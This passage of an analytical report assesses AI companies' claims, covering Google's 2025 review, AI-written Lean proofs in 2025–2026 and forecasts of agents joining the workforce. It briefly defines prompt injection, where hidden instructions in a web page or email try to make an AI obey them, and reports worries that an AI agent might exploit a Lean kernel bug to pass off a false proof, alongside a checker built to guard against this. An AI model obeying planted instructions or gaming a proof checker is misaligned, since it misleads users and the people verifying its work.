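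A better source had appeared a month before Google's review. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, traced citations to three core papers on AlphaFold 2, the version released in 2021. They found almost 2 million researchers whose publications were linked directly or indirectly to those papers. An indirect link can be slight, such as citing a paper that cites AlphaFold. They found 63,000 researchers whose papers cited AlphaFold directly and built on its methods, and about 726,000 more who built on methods further down the citation chain.

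These numbers are consistent with Google's 3 million, because many people consult a database without publishing anything, and a published paper may not cite every tool behind it. The right number depends on what "used" means. If it means AlphaFold visibly contributed to the methods of someone's published research, the direct count is about 2% of Google's figure.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also looked at effects, which a user count doesn't measure. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally determined protein structures than a baseline of other structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. The study used matching to make the groups similar, but the pair caution that it can't establish cause, because productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. They also warn that citations probably overstate day-to-day use. Google DeepMind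 supported the work financially or otherwise, but the Innovation Growth Lab, the policy group that carried it out, kept control of the methods and conclusions and published its code. Even with those limits, the study is much more informative than the total in Google's review.

The flood figure has a different weakness in that it excludes flash floods and flooding from the sea. Google wrote that its forecasts covered more than two billion people in 150 countries for "severe riverine floods", and Matias similarly describes coverage for "the most significant" river floods. Google's *9 ways AI is advancing science* gives the coverage for 2024 as 700 million people in 100 countries, so the population covered nearly tripled in a year if Google counted it the same way both times.

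The two billion figure counts people who live in places where Google forecasts floods. It doesn't show whether they saw a warning, whether it was correct or whether they could act on it. Manyika repeated the figure to Scientific American as an example of progress that can improve lives "at scale", but repeating it adds no evidence. To show a benefit, Google would need to report how many floods its system predicted, how many alarms were false, and what people did differently because of the warnings.

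In the earlier article, Google did claim that its original model was at least as reliable five days ahead as existing systems were for the current day, and that in 2024 it achieved the same accuracy seven days ahead. This claim describes capability against a clear baseline, which makes it more informative than the number of people covered. Oddly, the annual review included neither the claim nor an update to it.

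Matias gives a more useful count for another forecasting project. India's agriculture ministry and the University of Chicago used Google's NeuralGCM model to send monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. That is far fewer than two billion, but these people were actually sent a forecast. The count doesn't show whether the farmers planted differently or had better harvests.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

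In the review, Google wrote that Ironwood, a chip for running AI models that it announced in 2025, "was designed using a method called AlphaChip". AlphaChip is for one of the many stages of chip design, called macro placement. Macros are large blocks such as memory arrays, and their positions affect the chip's wire length, speed and power use. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

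AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It works as follows:

1. The software divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the many small logic cells into clusters.
2. The program places the macros one at a time, each at the center of a grid square.
3. A separate procedure positions the clusters around them.
4. The software computes a "proxy cost" from the length of the wiring, the density of the components and the congestion of the wires.
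5. The program receives the negative of this cost as its reward, so lower costs lead to higher rewards, and it adjusts how it will place macros next time.

The cost is only a proxy because measuring the finished chip's speed, power and area requires completing the rest of the layout, which takes far longer. Google can also train the program on other chip designs before using it on a new one.

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat simulated annealing, a much older technique that starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. Simulated annealing keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck.

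Others have had difficulty reproducing these results. "Stronger Baselines", a 2022 study at Google, concluded that properly implemented simulated annealing did better than the Nature method. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from public chip designs in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They note that Google released a version of its code in 2022, but that neither the code nor the data behind the Nature paper was fully available as of November 2025. Others could run but not read two parts of the software, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, so the critics had to reconstruct them.

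Google researchers replied to an earlier version of this work in 2024. The critics list five objections from that reply and changed their experiments in response to four.

| Google's objection | What the critics did |
|---|---|
| Their paper had not passed peer review | No experiment could answer this; they point to a separate peer-reviewed analysis by another critic |
| They had not trained AlphaChip on other designs first | They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also did their own pre-training |
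| Training may have stopped too early | They doubled it from 200 to 400 rounds and repeated failed runs on the largest designs |
| They used older chip technologies | They added designs for 7-nanometer technology, including one from Google's own public example |
| They used too little computing power | They used eight graphics processors and raised the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256 |

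In the new tests, Cheng and colleagues found that simulated annealing and human experts still did better than the latest AlphaChip, while using far fewer resources. They had also improved their annealing program, which now reached proxy scores up to 26% lower (lower is better) than the old one in the same time. To avoid relying on the proxy alone, they ran the layouts through a commercial design tool and measured power, speed and area.

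Google's own documentation weakens the objection about pre-training, which seemed the most serious because a program that learns from experience should do badly without any. The critics found a statement there that, on a public test design, training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper, which had used pre-training. Google's researchers can still argue that pre-training matters more on other designs. The objection about computing is also weaker than it might appear. Google had used 512 data-collecting processes, but its researchers had written elsewhere that adding more mainly speeds up training, and the critics gave their slower runs more time.

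The critics' tests have limits too. They deliberately left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because they wanted to evaluate the original claim. Google may well use that combination for its own chips. It also has private designs and years of experience tuning the system, and a method can work better for its developers than for anyone else. But better results at Google wouldn't establish the broad 2021 claim, which was about the method rather than one company's skill in using it.

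AlphaChip influenced later research, whichever side is right about its performance. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits it as the first method to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem. The paper proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts, because a hand-made formula misses some of what makes a layout good, such as how power reaches each part of the chip.

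The sentence about Ironwood is therefore a claim that AlphaChip was used, and it is probably true. That use is some evidence that Google's engineers find AlphaChip worthwhile. Showing that AlphaChip improved Ironwood would require comparing several methods on the same blocks of the chip, with the same time and computing power for each. Google has not published such a comparison.

### What the cancer experiment tested

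Google's list of health work includes an October 2025 article titled "How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway". Gemma is Google's family of freely downloadable models. Google developed the model in the article, Cell2Sentence-Scale, with Yale University. It has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and processes a cell's gene activity as a "sentence" that lists the gene names from most to least active.

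Many tumors escape the immune system because their cells display too few fragments of their own proteins on the surface. Displaying these fragments, called antigen presentation, lets immune cells detect that something is wrong with a cell. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase antigen presentation only where a weak immune signal was already present. They used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and it picked out silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2.

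According to Google's announcement, the team then tested the prediction in the laboratory on human cells of a type the model had not seen in training. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon, an immune signaling protein, had a modest effect. The two together raised antigen presentation by about 50%. This pattern matched the model's prediction, and it was a real test because the combination could easily have had no effect.

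The experiment didn't test whether immune cells would attack the treated cells or whether tumors would shrink in an animal. It also couldn't show whether a safe dose would work in patients. Most drug candidates that look promising in cell cultures fail at one of these later stages. Because this is a selected success, its significance also depends on how many of the model's other predictions the team tested and how many of those failed.

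The word "potential" keeps Google's title from being false, but "therapy pathway" makes a result in cultured cells sound closer to a treatment than it is. Matias was more accurate when he wrote that the model had generated "a novel hypothesis about cancer cellular behavior", though this slightly understates the result because it leaves out the successful laboratory test.

### "Our most secure model yet"

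In the review, Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and wrote that none of its earlier models had gone through such a "comprehensive set of safety evaluations". Both claims compare Gemini 3 only with Google's earlier models, so they could be true even if a rival's model were much safer.

The claim about evaluations describes how much testing Google did, not how well the model performed. A model can go through more tests than its predecessors and also fail more of them. The claim about security does describe performance, but checking it would require running the same attacks on Gemini 3 and its predecessors. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI system will obey them. Google could have reported the share of these attacks that succeeded against each model.

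When Google launched Gemini 3 in November, it also published a model card, which is a short technical description, and a report on tests for severe risks. It announced that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had received early access. The review's list of safety articles includes none of this. Two of the five articles listed are about checking whether AI made an image or a video. The other three date from April and September, before Gemini 3 launched. Judging by their titles and dates, none of the five appears to explain the claim that Gemini 3 is the "most secure" model.

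### What the review leaves out

In its review of 2025, Google reported no failed experiments, late products or missed targets, though a company of its size must have had some of each. The section on Google Labs, which releases experimental products, is openly a selection of the year's "most engaging" experiments. Such a selection is reasonable in a review, but readers can't estimate the success rate from it. The same is true of the research projects, where the selection is less explicit.

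Google mentions a commitment to measuring its technology's environmental impact but gives no figures for energy, water or spending. It also doesn't compare its models with any named rival, even where a comparison would have helped its case. For instance, it could have pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored ten points lower on Apex, although that result may not have come from OpenAI's strongest setting.

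A score can look different when compared with its cost and with rivals' results. In late 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how well leading models would do across MathArena's current tests, which use results from recent research papers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an expected score of 62.1% at $11.49 per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 80.6% at $1.07. A company could correctly report the 62.1% alone as a great advance over the year before, but a customer choosing a model for mathematics would want all four numbers.

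For judging the year's progress, the review's most important omission is a measure that covers both 2024 and 2025. The executives described 2024 as the year of "laying the multimodal foundations", meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text, and 2025 as the year when AI began to think and act. These descriptions are about different things, so they can't show how much the models improved. Google could have tested its best model from each December on the same questions. MathArena makes a similar comparison by using a statistical model to estimate how an older system would do on questions it never attempted. By this method, the best model of May 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, would score 17.6% on the tests where GPT-6.1 Sol gets 80.6%.

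Some of the achievements in the review also predate 2025 or were not Google's. The review includes the Nobel Prize in Physics that Michel Devoret, a Google researcher, shared in October 2025 for research done in the 1980s, before Google was founded in 1998. It also includes five years of AlphaFold use. AlphaFold was Google's own work, but it too predates 2025.

The further reading doesn't fill these gaps. Of the 44 articles that the review lists with dates, 43 have titles that present Google's own products, research, people or partnerships. The other is about the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that Google helped start. None of the titles suggests an outside evaluation of a Google product, even though the citation study of AlphaFold had come out in November and the AlphaChip dispute was more than three years old. The lists are useful for finding more detail on Google's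 claims, and some of the articles lead to scientific papers, but the lists are much less useful for finding out whether anyone else agrees.

Google had not published a review of 2026 by early December. The closest equivalent was its monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), published on 3 December. If an annual review follows, its byline will probably differ from that of the 2025 review. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving and Hassabis was taking a new role.

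In September, the remaining author, Manyika (2026), wrote in *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* that "the true measure of AI is who it helps". By that measure, Google would have to find out how many people in the areas covered by its flood forecasts received a warning in time and got out of the way, not just how many live there.

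## Mathematics: the 2025 medals, a withdrawn claim and the 2026 proofs

Anyone with enough skill and patience can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, whereas readers of Google's review have to take the company's word for how many people use its products. In July 2025, OpenAI had former contest medalists grade its model's proofs. By November 2026, people at several universities were using programs to check AI-written proofs one logical step at a time.

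### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. They must write full proofs, each worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and earned 35 points. OpenAI had not entered the contest and ran the test itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The model worked under the students' time limits, without the internet or other tools. In a post that Willison reproduced, Wei explained that three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the final score.

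Google announced its result on Monday. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that reasons at length. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, noted that this version had the same score as OpenAI's model and solved the same five problems. But Google had entered officially, and the competition's coordinators certified its score.

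The grading mattered because 35 was the lowest score that earned a gold medal. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* A model that solves five problems perfectly and gets nothing for the sixth scores exactly 35, so one deduction would have turned either gold into silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind made this point the day after OpenAI's announcement. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* quotes his argument that nobody can claim a medal without using the official marking guideline, which the organizers don't publish. The objection was fair, although Luong worked for a rival. OpenAI had posted its proofs online, where anyone could check them, which was good evidence that the five solutions were right but weaker evidence that the official graders would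 have given them full marks.

MathArena, the project behind the Apex test, gave the same six problems to models already available to the public. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19. It scored higher when MathArena counted the best of four attempts. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals should have surprised few people. Deep Think had solved a hard problem from the US olympiad by May, and weaker models had already shown much of the necessary skill in March. But as with o3, the laboratories' best result was far ahead of what customers could get that month.

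### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a public database of Paul Erdős's problems. It had 1,103 entries in October 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*. That month the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into the much stronger claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated Weil's claim.

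Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" in the database meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs.

Weil mistakenly described GPT-5's result as an advance on everything mathematicians knew, when he had measured it against one person's list. Bloom could correct the claim with little work because he knew the database and could look at the papers. A claim about a less well-documented set of problems might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

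Some critics then understated what the model had done. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet", but the person who maintains the collection had missed all ten solutions. A paper may settle an Erdős problem as a by-product, in different notation and without mentioning Erdős, so a keyword search won't find it. A model that still recognizes the problem can save a mathematician months of work on something solved years ago, and its user can check the answer by reading the paper. Terence Tao was among the mathematicians who emphasized what the model was useful for, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. If Weil had written that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open, the claim would have been true and still worth announcing.

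### Expert review in early 2026

A new proof has no earlier paper to compare it with, so someone has to read it. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company had also been confident about a proof that turned out to be wrong. People had helped to some extent by asking the model to refine or clarify its reasoning and by passing its work to ChatGPT for checking and formatting.

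In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about a question Erdős posed in 1946: if you place *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. OpenAI had asked Gowers for his commentary, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the disproof the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously so far.

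In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which includes new limits on how densely spheres can be packed and a disproof of a long-standing conjecture about groups. This time the proofs came with Lean code. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a reader of such a proof no longer needs to trust the model that wrote it. It also noted that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

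### The Riemann hypothesis and what a Lean check covers

People used to write formal proofs, which spell out every step down to the basic rules of logic, by hand. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The AI only had to translate a known proof. Two months later Claude helped produce a previously unknown proof.

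The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for this purpose have real part 1/2. One consequence is a tight limit on the error of li(*x*), the standard estimate of π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. For *x* above a few thousand,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

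There are about 279 trillion primes below 10^16, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 150 million, or about one prime in two million.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

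**Is the formal statement the right one?** Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement but won't accept a proof of it. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote conditions that no numbers can meet, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true.

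This test takes more work when the statement needs more new definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where number theorists had vetted it. By contrast, the company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside Mathlib, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since a statement built on wrong definitions would probably be false.

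One check is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Xena to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out, so Anthropic gave Xena access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that they had compiled the code and obtained the same file.

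A library of 17 million lines could contain an altered definition under a familiar name, so the theorem it proves might not be the actual Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a short file that states the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement.

**Is the proof valid?** Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that must approve every proof, but the kernel can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one to pass off a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen any agent try this unless asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent, which nearly all of mathematics assumes. Con-leche,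 Lean's own kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages all accepted the Riemann proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, assuming the result as an extra axiom. The verdicts come from the checking programs, the scripts are public, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT reached the same result, which lessens the concern about independence raised by Rubinstein's use of Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the check.

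Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the 17-million-line proof in about 76,000 lines. The shorter version also passed, so the original length is a poor guide to how difficult the proof was.

### OpenAI's October and December results

By 6 October 2026, OpenAI had published 722 papers on 372 groups of open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is listed first among the computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

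This conjecture is about puzzles with many variables and many rules. Each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one leaves only one allowed value for the other. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. You can pick a value for one variable, use the rules to work out the rest, and try another value if they clash. The conjecture says that the problem becomes very hard once a few rules have to fail. If it is true, and the variables have enough possible values, then even telling a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can hold is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

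Computer scientists had already worked out what would follow if the conjecture were true. One consequence concerns the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof of the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI released a Lean version of this proof as well. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Lean can't be used to judge novelty, because it doesn't distinguish new ideas from routine calculations.

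The rest of the release was uneven. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted the release's contents in *On mass-produced math*. The table gives their percentages as approximate numbers.

| | Number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with published results | 372 | 9% |
| Problems that OpenAI says the model solved fully | about 234 | 6% |
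| Problems with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |
| Results with published prompts | 10 | 0.3% |

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't always check the paper's main result. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file together could easily assume that it does.

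In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, by stretching and bending, also matches it smoothly, without creases. A single exception is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres, for which the smooth match is impossible, and proved the main result in Lean.

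### What a correct proof leaves open

If a proof passes all four tests, the theorem is true no matter who found the proof or how, but the tests show almost nothing about how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So a specialist in number theory steered at least part of the search, and nobody can tell from the Lean files how far Claude would have got with someone else.

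OpenAI makes a stronger claim about autonomy, that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But it published the prompts for only ten results, and a prompt can contain a valuable hint. OpenAI also said that one of the most impressive results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis that rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more computing than the others.

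Hints can also come from other people's work. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied this. The Lean check of the proof can't resolve the dispute.

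The reported costs are also incomplete. OpenAI put its ten August results at less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI gave more detail in October, reporting in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. That is still cheap for research mathematics, but about eleven times the figure for the successes alone.

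The number of failures also affects how capable the model looks. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% in October. Both rates could be accurate, because a rate depends heavily on which problems a company chooses and whether it counts partial solutions. For the Riemann proof, neither the communities' certificate nor Rubinstein's record covers what Anthropic spent or how many approaches failed.

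A theorem can also be certain before anyone properly understands why it is true. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account of the Riemann proof with the help of three companies' AI models. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study had raised this problem in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after a survey with more than 600 replies. Authors, by long-standing custom, understand their own proofs and answer questions about them. The group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI consulted the group and drew on its advice about how to publish, but said it was important to keep testing its internal models.

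Finally, a 9% success rate is much more useful when a program can pick out the successes. If all 4,000 attempts were in Lean, with agreed statements, a computer could discard the failures without anyone reading them. With 4,000 business plans or medical diagnoses, someone would have to find the few hundred good ones by hand, or act on bad ones. The same is true of proofs with no formal version, as OpenAI found with First Proof and again with the sign error. A checker can also reward a model automatically during training, which isn't possible for most other kinds of work. The 2026 proofs show that AI can now do some of the hardest work in mathematics, but they are weak evidence of how reliable it is at open-ended tasks, where outside groups have measured slower progress.

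## The forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Most paid work cannot be checked automatically the way a proof can be in Lean. In January 2025, Altman forecast that AI might soon start doing such work.

On 6 January, Altman (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in the essay "Reflections" that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that operates software itself to carry out a task with many steps, such as fixing a bug or booking a trip.

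Altman named a year and an outcome, so others could compare his forecast with what happened. But he worded it so loosely that people who agreed about the events of 2025 could still disagree about whether he was right.

### What would have made the forecast wrong

Taken literally, Altman's forecast can't be wrong, because "may" allows for any outcome. He could have avoided this by giving a probability. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 20% scores the reverse. "May" is compatible with both probabilities, so Altman's forecast can't be graded this way.

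Readers understandably took Altman's forecast as more than a mere possibility. He had written in the previous sentence that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, and he knew which products his company was about to release. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) reported him as predicting that agents "will" join the workforce. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) described companies' excitement at the possibility of using agents "instead of expensive humans".

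The other terms are vague too. Altman put "join the workforce" in quotation marks and didn't explain it. "First" sets a low bar, because the first agents could be very few. He also didn't specify how large a "material" change is, how many companies it had to affect, or whether "output" meant revenue, products or lines of code. The sentence therefore has at least four readings:

| Reading | What would refute it |
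|---|---|
| Agents might do this in 2025 | Nothing that happened in 2025 |
| Agents noticeably change the output of a few companies | Finding no such company |
| Agents do much of the work in one occupation, such as programming | Programmers at most companies still writing nearly all their code themselves |
| Companies hand agents whole projects in many kinds of office work | Agents failing at most such projects |

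Altman's February 2025 essay "Three Observations" fits a modest reading of the January forecast. In it, he described a future software agent as a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker" that would eventually handle tasks of up to a couple of days, with a lot of human supervision, and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He also expected people to spend their time in 2025 mostly as they had in 2024.

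In June, Sam Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", and gave programming as his example. This is a weaker claim than his January forecast, although it sounds as if the forecast had come true. It is only about what agents can do, whereas the forecast was about agents working in companies and changing what those companies produce.

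### Two verdicts at the end of the year

A year after "Reflections", the computer scientist and author Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that "none of that ended up happening". He took Altman to mean that a manager would assign projects to an agent as if it were an employee. He also cited Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who had said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport's main example of failure was OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu on a property site without selecting an option.

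Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gave a very different account of the year. In a post of 27 December 2025 that Willison (2025) reproduced, Cherny recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write simple commands and had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time. He said that in the past thirty days he had merged 259 sets of changes into a code base, adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000, and that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, had written "every single line".

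Newport's and Cherny's claims are largely compatible. Newport judged whether agents could take over major parts of many kinds of jobs, and he agreed that coding agents were impressive. Cherny described one programmer's work. Cherny's account supports the forecast if it meant that agents would noticeably change the output of a few companies. It is also an early sign that agents might do much of the work in one occupation.

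Newport made one mistake that favors his verdict, which was to place the best evidence for Altman's forecast before 2025. He wrote that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become adept "in previous years", but Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring. (An older OpenAI model for completing code was also called Codex.)

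Cherny's numbers are also weaker evidence than they look. He averaged almost nine sets of changes a day, but he didn't report how many he managed before Claude Code. His figures show who typed the code, not how much more he got done. He presumably spent part of the month deciding what to build and checking the results. He also created the tool, so he probably knew how to use it better than almost anyone, and he had an interest in its reputation. Finding out whether agents make programmers faster would require comparing the same kind of work with and without agents.

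### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun such a comparison in February 2025. Its first trial involved 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Each developer listed tasks they already planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and compared how long the two groups of tasks took. Without random assignment, developers might have used AI mainly for easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

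Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, according to METR's February update (METR, 2026). On average, the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, which means they thought it had saved them roughly 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken about 80.

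The trial ended in June 2025, so it mostly tested tools from before or just after the first coding agents came out. Its participants also knew their projects unusually well. Beginners, or people working on unfamiliar code, might have gained more from the same tools. But companies would most like to speed up the work of experienced programmers, and the trial is strong evidence against relying on those programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

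METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 (16 developers) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

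Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. The change between the trials, from 19% longer to 18% shorter, is more informative. It is a shift of 37 points, with a margin of error of about 30 if these are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent. That suggests a real improvement during 2025, but the six developers who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did, which could account for some of the shift.

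METR considers its new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

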